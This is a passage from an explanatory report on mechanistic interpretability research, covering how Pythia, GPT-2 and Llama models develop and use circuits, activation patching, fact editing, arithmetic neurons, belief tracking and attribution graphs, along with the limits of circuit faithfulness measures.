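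The memorisation study tested an idea that several of the researchers held, that a model is more likely to memorise text it reads late in training. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. If the position in training makes no difference, memorised sequences should turn up at a constant average rate λ per batch, and the chance of finding k of them in a batch should follow the Poisson formula:

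P(k) = λ^k × exp(−λ) / k!

If the rate of memorisation rose or fell strongly during training, more batches would have unusually many or unusually few memorised sequences than this formula predicts. Biderman and colleagues found that the formula fitted the 12-billion-parameter model extremely well, with or without duplicates in the data. A developer therefore can't stop a model from memorising a sensitive text by moving it to the beginning or end of training. Biderman and colleagues still suggest putting such texts at the beginning, so that the developer can detect memorisation before paying for the rest of the training.

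The third study tested whether models do better on numbers that appeared more often in their training data. Each model answered questions such as "What is 24 times 7?", and the study counted how often the first number had appeared in the text each checkpoint had been trained on. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the most frequent 10% of numbers and the least frequent 10%, when the prompt included four solved examples.

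| Step | Tokens seen | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 27 billion | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 82 billion | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 136 billion | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

Biderman and colleagues describe a "phase change" after step 65,000, when accuracy began to depend on frequency in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The multiplication results look more gradual, since the gap in the two largest models was already around 30 points at step 39,000. The study is also weaker evidence about causes than the one on pronouns, because the researchers counted the numbers in the text but didn't change them. Frequent numbers might be easier for another reason, such as that small and round numbers are both common and easy to multiply.

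All three studies are about behaviour. They connect what a model read with what it does, and leave out what happens in between.

### Circuits that keep their method and change their parts

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used an automatic method to find a circuit for each of four simple tasks at each of the 154 checkpoints, in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They required each circuit to keep at least 80% of the full model's performance. In one task, the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". In another, called Greater-Than, the prompt describes a war lasting from 1732 to "17", and the model should complete the second year with a number above 32. The other two tasks test whether pronouns match names and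 whether verbs match their subjects.

Earlier research on other models had identified the types of attention head involved. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, the head raises the score of "B". A successor head raises the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". A name-mover head copies the correct name to the end of the sentence about Mary.

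Most of the models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. Greater-Than performance appeared right afterwards, and successor heads formed around the same time. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or as the models began to choose "Mary". This timing makes it likely, though not certain, that the heads produced the abilities.

Larger models did not always learn faster. On the Mary task, models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models learned about as fast as the 160-million model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the heads can form only so quickly at any model size.

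Individual heads were much less permanent than the abilities they supported. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover at about 4 billion tokens (step 1,900) and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion (step 14,300). The main successor head, head 9 of layer 5, lost its role towards the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 began to behave more like a successor head. The model's performance hardly changed, because other heads took over.

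To find out whether the method had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished 160-million-parameter model chooses "Mary". Induction heads detect that "John" is a repeat. A second group of heads uses this to direct the name-movers towards "Mary", while a third group lowers the score of "John". They then measured how much of the total effect went through each connection at earlier checkpoints and in larger models. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. These shares stayed stable even when individual heads changed roles.

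An explanation that names specific heads can become false as training continues, while one that describes the algorithm can stay true. "Head 6 of layer 4 moves the name" would have been true for about a tenth of this model's training and false afterwards, but "some heads detect the repeat and others copy the remaining name" held from the time the circuit formed. The circuits differed slightly between model sizes. Larger models tended to have larger circuits and also used duplicate-token heads, which the 160-million-parameter model did not.

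The evidence has some weaknesses. Tigges and colleagues tested earlier checkpoints for a method they already knew from the final one, and with a share of 50%, other processes could be operating alongside it. The tasks had to be simple enough for small models, and the researchers expect that harder tasks might allow more varied methods. Models of all sizes were trained on the same text in the same order, and that order could partly explain why their timing agrees.

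### Repeating the training run

One way to check this is to train the same model again with different random choices. Biderman and colleagues had decided against it, estimating that 25 runs of each model would cost about $10 million. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of each of five small model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These 45 new runs added about 7,000 public checkpoints and brought the total to 50 runs, including the originals. Each run has its own seed, a number that fixes both the random starting weights and how the software divides the text into batches. Because both change together, researchers can't tell from these runs which matters more.

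The runs developed alike in most respects. Useful learning began around step 1,000 at every model size, and probes could recover rapidly increasing amounts of information about grammar and meaning from the activations until about step 10,000. The induction heads also appeared around step 1,000, so this timing probably doesn't depend on one particular order of text.

The runs agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the models' choices on multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

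κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

From about step 10,000, κ was around 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of them. Two runs with almost the same accuracy can therefore disagree on more than a third of the test.

In two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, training error spiked and accuracy dropped suddenly. Statistics calculated from the weights, such as their average size and spread, distinguished these runs from the others long before their test results fell. However, the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, so the method wouldn't save a developer much money.

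A researcher who picked one 410-million-parameter run at random would have had a one in five chance of studying an outlier. Van der Wal and colleagues did not look for circuits in the new runs, so their results don't show whether each seed learns the same method for choosing "Mary". The results give good reason to trust a single run on broad timing, but much less reason to trust it on a particular answer. A single run is also weak evidence for a claim about a particular head, since heads changed roles within one run.

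### Which texts build an induction head

Recent studies have looked further into the causes of what Tigges and colleagues observed. The strongest, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026), traced induction heads to individual pieces of training text and then retrained the models to check the result.

They first chose a measure f of how strongly a head does its job. For an induction head, f is the amount that the head adds to the score of the correct next token in random sequences that repeat. They then estimated how f would change if a training sample z had counted slightly more:

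influence of z = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the measure, L(z) is the model's error on the sample, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of that error. H describes how the gradients change as the weights change, and the researchers approximated it because the exact calculation takes far too much computation. They calculated everything over the weights of one head instead of the whole model. A large positive influence means training more on z should strengthen that head.

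Even for small models, doing this for all 300 billion tokens would have taken too much compute. Chen and colleagues restricted it to the period in which the heads form, and scored every training sample from that period. The most influential samples were highly repetitive. They included XML and LaTeX code, database entries, and meaningless strings that repeated the same few letters.

These scores are only estimates, so the researchers checked them by retraining Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They either ignored the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, or inserted extra copies of them. They otherwise kept the original Pythia settings, including the order of the data. Removing the samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form earlier. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect.

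The chosen samples mainly changed how quickly the heads developed, since the heads eventually reached similar strength with or without them. Influential samples from earlier or later in training worked as well as those from the period when the heads formed. The heads kept developing when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples in that period. The ability to continue patterns therefore seems to build up from repetition throughout the data rather than from a few documents, though some texts contain more repetition than others.

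Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. They compared the model's error at the 500th token of a passage with its average error on the first 50. Slowing the development of induction heads made this ability worse, and speeding it up made the ability better. They call this direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because repetitive text might improve both the heads and some other component that uses context. The researchers accept that there could be such hidden factors.

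An older experiment avoids the problem by changing the architecture instead of the text. An induction head normally depends on another head in an earlier layer, which records the previous token. As Barez and colleagues recount, Olsson and colleagues in 2022 built this record into the attention calculation, so that one layer was enough. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Together, the two experiments make a strong case, although both used models far smaller than commercial ones. Chen and colleagues calculated influence scores in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but retraining at that size was too expensive.

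### Following thousands of features at once

The other leading study covers far more of the model but offers less certainty about causes. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features across 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes all the checkpoints with one shared list of features. It learns a separate vector for each feature at each checkpoint, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present. A length near zero means the feature doesn't exist yet or has disappeared.

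They applied this to one middle layer in each model, with 98,304 features in the smaller one and 32,768 in the larger. Some features already existed in the random starting weights. These features dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered and then faded slowly. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, and most of these lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. At about the same step, most features changed direction so much that their new directions were almost at right angles to their old ones. After that they turned only gradually.

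Ge and colleagues also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 to 5. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in timing. The order was clearer when features were classified by simple rules. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

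Tigges and colleagues found induction heads much earlier, near step 1,000. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a head can start copying patterns before a middle layer has developed separate features for many kinds of pattern. But they show that researchers' answer to when a model learned induction depends on what they measure.

Ge and colleagues also estimated how much individual features contribute to tasks such as matching verbs with their subjects. They multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient of the task score, and they report causal connections between the growth of features and the growth of performance. This method approximates what an intervention would do at a given checkpoint. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they did not retrain a model to test whether preventing a feature from forming would prevent the ability.

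A similar study of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), found that features for grammatical categories replaced features for particular words. This shift continued after accuracy on grammar tests had stopped improving. Researchers could not have detected it from the test scores or the final weights.

### Beyond Pythia

Tigges and colleagues left out the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) because some checkpoints were missing at the time. According to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), Ai2 has since published 267 checkpoints of the OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters, which trained on 4 trillion tokens, over 13 times as many as Pythia. The training data is also public, so researchers with enough computing power could train a model on an altered version of it.

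Researchers can use OLMo to test whether the Pythia results hold in other models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and finds that induction heads formed early in all three. About two thirds of each model's final induction heads were identifiable after 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 10 billion in OLMo 1B and 41 billion in OLMoE. The fraction is coarse for OLMo 1B because its final circuit has only three heads.

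Other abilities appear at very different points in training depending on the model's size. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines a task in which a prompt pairs examples with labels. OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters could both copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested. Between 315 and 839 billion tokens, the smaller model learned not to copy when no label had been repeated, which the larger model had mostly learned by 42 billion. Only the larger model learned to find the right label by its class, reaching 67% accuracy by 630 billion tokens. The finding that abilities emerge after the same amount of text in every size may therefore apply mainly to easy tasks. Pythia 1.4B performed at chance throughout, so it provided no evidence about the order in which these abilities appear.

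The spacing of checkpoints is another limit. Induction heads form close to step 1,000, but Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000. For a closer view, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) trained its own 14-million-parameter Pythia model and saved it every 100 steps. The new run used the same data in a different order and on different hardware, so its checkpoints are not a more detailed record of the original run.

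Larger commercial models also go through more kinds of training. Pythia trains on the same data mixture throughout, but OLMo-2 finishes with a short stage on selected, higher-quality text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that during this stage, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on addition and from 27% to 60% on a set of school science questions. The researchers think this is probably because the selected text resembles these tasks. A theory of how models develop based only on Pythia would not account for such late jumps.

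After pretraining, developers usually train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Pythia has no such stage, but researchers can follow it in a few other models. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) includes checkpoints from every stage of Tülu 3.1, which Ai2 built by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions. But Llama's own training data is private, so nobody outside Meta can trace Tülu's behaviour all the way back to the text Llama was trained on. The clearest evidence about causes inside a model came from experiments with altered text, which used models with at most 160 million parameters. No result from a model that small shows when, or from what, a much larger commercial assistant learned to refuse a request.

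## Tracing single behaviours in GPT-2 and Llama

Researchers found the most studied language model circuit in GPT-2 small, and have since used similar methods on Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. Nearly all of this work depends on activation patching.

### Activation patching step by step

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The procedure is:

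1. Run the prompt and save the activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run a corrupted prompt. Here the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, or a few neighbouring ones, with the values saved in step 1.
4. Calculate how much of the lost probability came back.
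5. Repeat for every layer and every position in the text.

The formula for step 4 has the same form as the one for the pillow and bucket stories, with probabilities in place of scores:

share restored = (p patched − p corrupted) / (p original − p corrupted)

If a patch raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.5, the share would be (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 54%.

Most researchers now corrupt a prompt by changing its words. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching finds only the components that process what differs between the two prompts. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark. Patching between one of these prompts and its Italian translation would find components that handle the language.

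The direction of the patch matters too. Suppose component C needs the right input from both A and B. Restoring A in a corrupted run does nothing, because B is still corrupted, so a researcher might conclude that A is irrelevant. Breaking A in a normal run shows that it matters. But if C needs only one of the two, breaking A does nothing because B is enough, and only restoring A in a corrupted run reveals its role. Careful researchers therefore patch in both directions.

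Heimersheim and Nanda also warn about measuring effects in probabilities. Adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. They prefer the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. If the difference is d, the right answer is exp(d) times as probable as the wrong one.

### How GPT-2 small picks "Mary"

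Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the task that Tigges and colleagues later followed through Pythia's training. They generated many such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy at only 79.7%, probably because it counts an answer as right only if the name is the model's top prediction.)

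This task needs only a simple method, which is to find all the names so far, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this method.

| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads | 9 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before, and record where |
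| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Carry this to the end of the sentence and turn the name-movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name-movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name-movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name-movers | 8 | Copy the name if the ordinary name-movers stop working |

The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, which replaces a head's direct contribution to one later component and leaves its other effects alone. The replacement values came from the same sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Three heads in the last few layers pushed the output most strongly towards "Mary". The researchers then looked for heads that influence those three, and repeated this step back to the names.

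They also checked what the heads do outside these sentences. They calculated what a name-mover would write if it attended entirely to a given name, and that name was among the top five predicted tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for its position in the sentence, and the position signal mattered more.

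When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name-movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The researchers suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Because of such backups, a researcher can disable a component, see little change and wrongly conclude that it had no role.

They measured the circuit's faithfulness by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the sentences with three names. The circuit alone had a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. The full model typically makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", and the circuit makes it about 22 times as likely.

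This test left the feed-forward networks running. Disabling any one of them after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all of them made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore explains the attention heads but omits something the model needs.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was complete, meaning that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally. This held when they removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found some that left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two logit differences, almost as large as the full model's logit difference before any removals. They also built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It did much worse when heads were removed at random, yet its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's,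 closer than the 26-head circuit's, so a circuit can score higher on faithfulness and still be a worse explanation.

### How the score depends on the test

The 87% also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tested the same circuit in several other reasonable ways. Removing individual connections between heads, instead of whole heads, gave much higher scores. Replacing the removed activations with those from one other sentence, instead of an average over many, gave lower scores. Some versions scored above 100%, which means the circuit gave "Mary" a larger lead over "John" than the full model does. Others scored below zero, which means the circuit ranked "John" above "Mary". The median was well over 100% in the version that best matches what Wang and colleagues claim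 about the circuit.

The score even depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. If the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2, averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Dividing first also produced substantially higher scores on the real data.

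Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness score varied widely between prompts. Some prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, and scores were consistently higher when "John" came before "Mary" than the other way round. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues then turned to tiny transformers that researchers compile from a known program instead of training, so that the correct circuit is known. In one of these, a connection carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activations with those from another input changes nothing, so by that test the connection isn't part of the circuit, but replacing them with zeros breaks the model, so by that test it is. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all three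 were perfect when Miller and colleagues compared each method's result with the circuit that matched its way of removing components.

A faithfulness percentage therefore means little without the prompts and the method of removal. This is a reason not to read the name-completion circuit's 87% as the share of the behaviour that is understood. It doesn't refute the circuit, since some of the evidence, such as the test of copying, doesn't depend on the score.

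### When both names appear twice

Wang and colleagues used their explanation to predict a weakness. If the model works by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. They inserted a short sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 small gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra "John" in the middle sentence didn't increase the errors, so the added text alone didn't cause them. They admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

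In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran both the full model and the circuit on sentences with extra mentions of "Mary". The explanation was right that the model would do worse, but taken literally it predicts complete failure, because removing the repeated names leaves none.

| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
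|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did far better than the full model because of how it was tested. In the full model, the second "Mary" also reaches the heads that detect repetition, so the S-inhibition heads divide their attention between the two names. To test the circuit, researchers remove every connection outside it, including those that would carry the second "Mary". Only the second "John" gets through, so the circuit always suppresses "John" and gets the right answer.

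Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered sentences. The circuits they found used all the same heads and most of the same connections, with an overlap of 92% for two mentions and 85% for three. So the model used the same heads on the altered sentences but no longer followed the three-step method. Tigges and colleagues found the reverse during Pythia's training, when individual heads changed roles but the method stayed the same.

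### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

If a circuit explains a behaviour, it should help people change that behaviour. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) seemed to show that it does. The researchers traced how facts such as the Space Needle's location are recalled in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The largest effects were in feed-forward networks in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Their editing method, ROME, treats one of these networks as a store of keys and values. The key is roughly "Space Needle" and the value is the information the model stores about it. ROME slightly changes one table of weights so that the same key leads to a new value, and the model then gives a different city.

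Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked fact by fact, with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each one, they measured how much of the right answer's probability patching restored at a given layer. They also measured how well ROME could insert a false answer at that layer:

edit success = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Here p is the probability of the false answer. The two measures should rise together if facts are easiest to change where patching finds them, but at layer 6, the one ROME normally edits in GPT-J, their correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8%.

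ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for patching to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more to explain, yet the patching results added at most 3.2 percentage points. Further tests on GPT-2 XL supported the same conclusion.

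They suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the model stored at another. On this view, patching shows where the information is during normal processing, while editing shows where a change would be effective. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites this difference as a reason to test ROME layer by layer, in a Pythia model and in Mamba, which has a different architecture.

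Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores something by editing that place and showing that the behaviour changes. The result also weakens this kind of evidence, because if an edit would have worked just as well ten layers away, its success is little evidence for the original location.

### Arithmetic in Llama 3

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama 3 8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that its method lies between a general procedure, like the column subtraction children learn at school, and memorising the answers.

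Llama 3 represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token rather than as separate digits. To find which components matter for arithmetic, researchers patched in activations from unrelated problems such as "21 + 17 =". Only a few attention heads mattered, and these copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. From layer 16 onwards, feed-forward networks at that position produce the answer. When averages replaced all activations outside this circuit, its faithfulness on new problems was 96%. This score measures how close the right answer comes to being the model's top choice, not the share of problems the circuit gets right. The test included only problems that the full model had answered correctly.

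Nikankin and colleagues next looked at neurons, the individual units of a feed-forward network. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for good performance. Many follow a recognisable rule. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. When the correct answer is 158, such neurons each raise its score a little, and together they make it the top answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". Their software matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule.

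If the account is right, disabling the neurons for one rule should mainly affect problems that fit that rule. It did, but accuracy on those problems fell by only 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, because other rules still supported the right answer. In a stricter test, the researchers used only the numbers in a problem to predict which neurons would matter for it. Disabling those neurons reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons for unrelated rules. This comes close to the test of understanding described at the start, because the researchers used the rules to predict how an intervention would affect individual problems.

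The account is less useful for predicting mistakes. The researchers expected the model to fail when too few rules applied, but problems it got wrong matched slightly more neurons on average than problems it got right. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was a little weaker when the model failed, but that difference is probably too small to predict which problems it will get wrong.

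Nikankin and colleagues found similar mechanisms in Llama 3 70B, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, and saw the rules build up gradually across Pythia's checkpoints. They note that people chose the categories of rule, so the categories may reflect what humans find easy to recognise. A model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently.

### Tracking beliefs in larger Llama models

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied a more complex task, tracking what characters in a story believe. They worked mainly with Llama 3 70B, but also ran their experiments on Qwen2.5 14B and, at reduced numerical precision, Llama 3.1 405B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If neither can see the other, Carla believes that the cup contains coffee, while Bob doesn't know what is in the cup.

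According to Prakash and colleagues, the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels of the matching character and container. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their labels to find the drink's label, "second drink". In later layers it uses this label to fetch the word "coffee". The researchers call these steps lookbacks. In each, one copy of a label stays with the stored information and the model uses another copy to find it later, a bit like a cloakroom ticket.

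The best evidence comes from an experiment that tested a surprising prediction. The researchers used a second story with new drinks and with the characters and containers in the opposite order. Its correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the activation at the end of this prompt into the same position in the first prompt, whose correct answer was "coffee".

If the copied activation contains the word itself, the model should answer "tea". If it contains only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. In Llama 3 70B, patching any layer from 34 to 52 led to "beer", which is hard to explain unless the activation contained something like the label. Patching after layer 56 led to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, so the model seems to swap the label for the word somewhere between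 layers 52 and 56.

Some stories also specify that one character can see what the other does. The model then forms an extra label for who is watching whom and uses it to fetch information about the character being watched.

All 80 examples came from a template with two characters and two containers, though Prakash and colleagues report finding the same mechanism with stories from BigToM, a dataset by other researchers. The 80 examples were also all stories that the model handled correctly, so the main experiments don't show what happens when it gets a character's beliefs wrong, which is when someone relying on the model would most want an explanation.

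### Attribution graphs

In each of these studies, researchers did a lot of work on a single task. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that produces a draft diagram of a model's computation for a single prompt, and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describe how the method works.

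The method starts with transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that learn to imitate feed-forward networks. A transcoder takes the network's input and predicts its output using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers substitute transcoders for the feed-forward networks to build a replacement model whose parts are easier to interpret. In Anthropic's version, a feature in one layer can contribute directly to several later layers.

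The software then runs a prompt and fixes the attention proportions at the values they took. With attention fixed, it can calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight is how much the input to t changes when s increases by one. If s has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, s contributes 2 to the input of t. The resulting attribution graph has a node for each token of the prompt, each active feature and each likely next token, and lines between the nodes show the contributions. The software removes the weakest nodes and lines, and people group the remaining features and work out what they represent. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a graph might have a Dallas feature that contributes to a Texas feature, which raises the score of "Austin". Researchers can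 test this by suppressing the Texas feature in the original model and seeing whether the answer changes.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it can be wrong about the original model wherever the transcoders are inaccurate. Holding the attention patterns fixed also leaves out part of the explanation. In the name-completion circuit, the main question is why the name-movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Because an attribution graph doesn't explain attention patterns, it could show "Mary" reaching the output without showing which heads made the name-movers attend to it.

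Nobody outside Anthropic can run the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Anthropic supported an open release of the software, circuit-tracer, for two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Neuronpedia also displays graphs for selected models. Outsiders have mostly used the release to try the method on new tasks and to automate more of it. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses graphs from Gemma 2 2B to judge whether code written by a language model is correct. A single processor was enough, but the researchers skipped prompts of more than 550 characters and kept at most 8,192 features per graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses GPT-5 mini, a closed model, to describe each feature from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends the method to Gemma 3 4B, which also accepts images,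 using newly trained transcoders.

Researchers have also used the release to test specific claims and to question the method. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) examined whether models plan a rhyme before they reach it. They counted a case as planning only if a feature for the rhyming word was active before the model wrote the word, and changing that feature affected whether the model wrote it. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) cites a post by Lange and colleagues, who argue that training pushes cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic used, towards learning unfaithful circuits. For example, a feature that feeds several later layers directly could skip an intermediate step that the real model takes. Because the weights and transcoders are public, other people can check whether this happens.

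### How well circuits hold up and how much they cover

In 2025 researchers released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare circuit-finding methods on the same tasks. Studies from 2026 disagree about how reliable those methods are.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) returned to name completion in GPT-2 and used a fast automatic method to find circuits with 5% of the model's connections. When tested on the kind of sentence used to find them, these circuits had faithfulness scores between −0.85 and 0.40, where 1 would match the full model. In the comparison of name orders, every circuit scored higher when "John" came first, even the circuit found on sentences where "Mary" came first. This agrees with Miller and colleagues' finding for the hand-made circuit and suggests that the score depends partly on the sentence. The low scores may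 be due more to this method and circuit size than to the lack of a good circuit, since Wang and colleagues' circuit did much better.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) offers the best evidence on the other side, that at least some circuits are not accidents of the examples used to find them. It searches GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B for circuits that handle the distinction between living and non-living things, and repeats the search with three different sets of examples. For any two circuits, the connections found in both made up 80% to 100% of those found in either. Random circuits of the same size recovered essentially none of the behaviour. However, all three sets tested the same task, so they may not show what would happen with quite different wording.

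Researchers may also be able to make circuits more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) extends existing search methods with a procedure that guarantees some stability when the examples change. In tests on GPT-2, the resulting circuits were at least as accurate with up to 80% fewer connections. Across the image and language models tested, accuracy on unfamiliar inputs improved by up to 56%.

Even a stable circuit explains very little of what a model does. GPT-2 small gives "Mary" an average probability of 49%, and nearly all of the rest goes to words other than "John". The 26 heads explain why the model ranks "Mary" above "John", but not why it predicts a name at all. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, the researchers found that some of the heads that directly affect the answer don't attend to either name, so the explanation may not hold even for a closely related model.

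Arithmetic in Llama 3 is similarly divided, with about 45% of the important neurons for each operation unique to that operation. Nikankin and colleagues therefore had to analyse addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as four separate circuits. Their prompts contained two numbers and no words, with no number or answer above 1,000. An attribution graph covers even less, because it describes a single prompt, and changing even one word requires a new graph.

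## Released sparse autoencoders: Gemma Scope and its tests

Nikankin and colleagues found simple rules for most of Llama 3's arithmetic neurons. Many neurons are much harder to describe because they are polysemantic, meaning they become active in unrelated contexts. If a neuron responds to court citations, Korean text and the names of kitchen tools, a researcher who sees it active learns little about what the model is processing.

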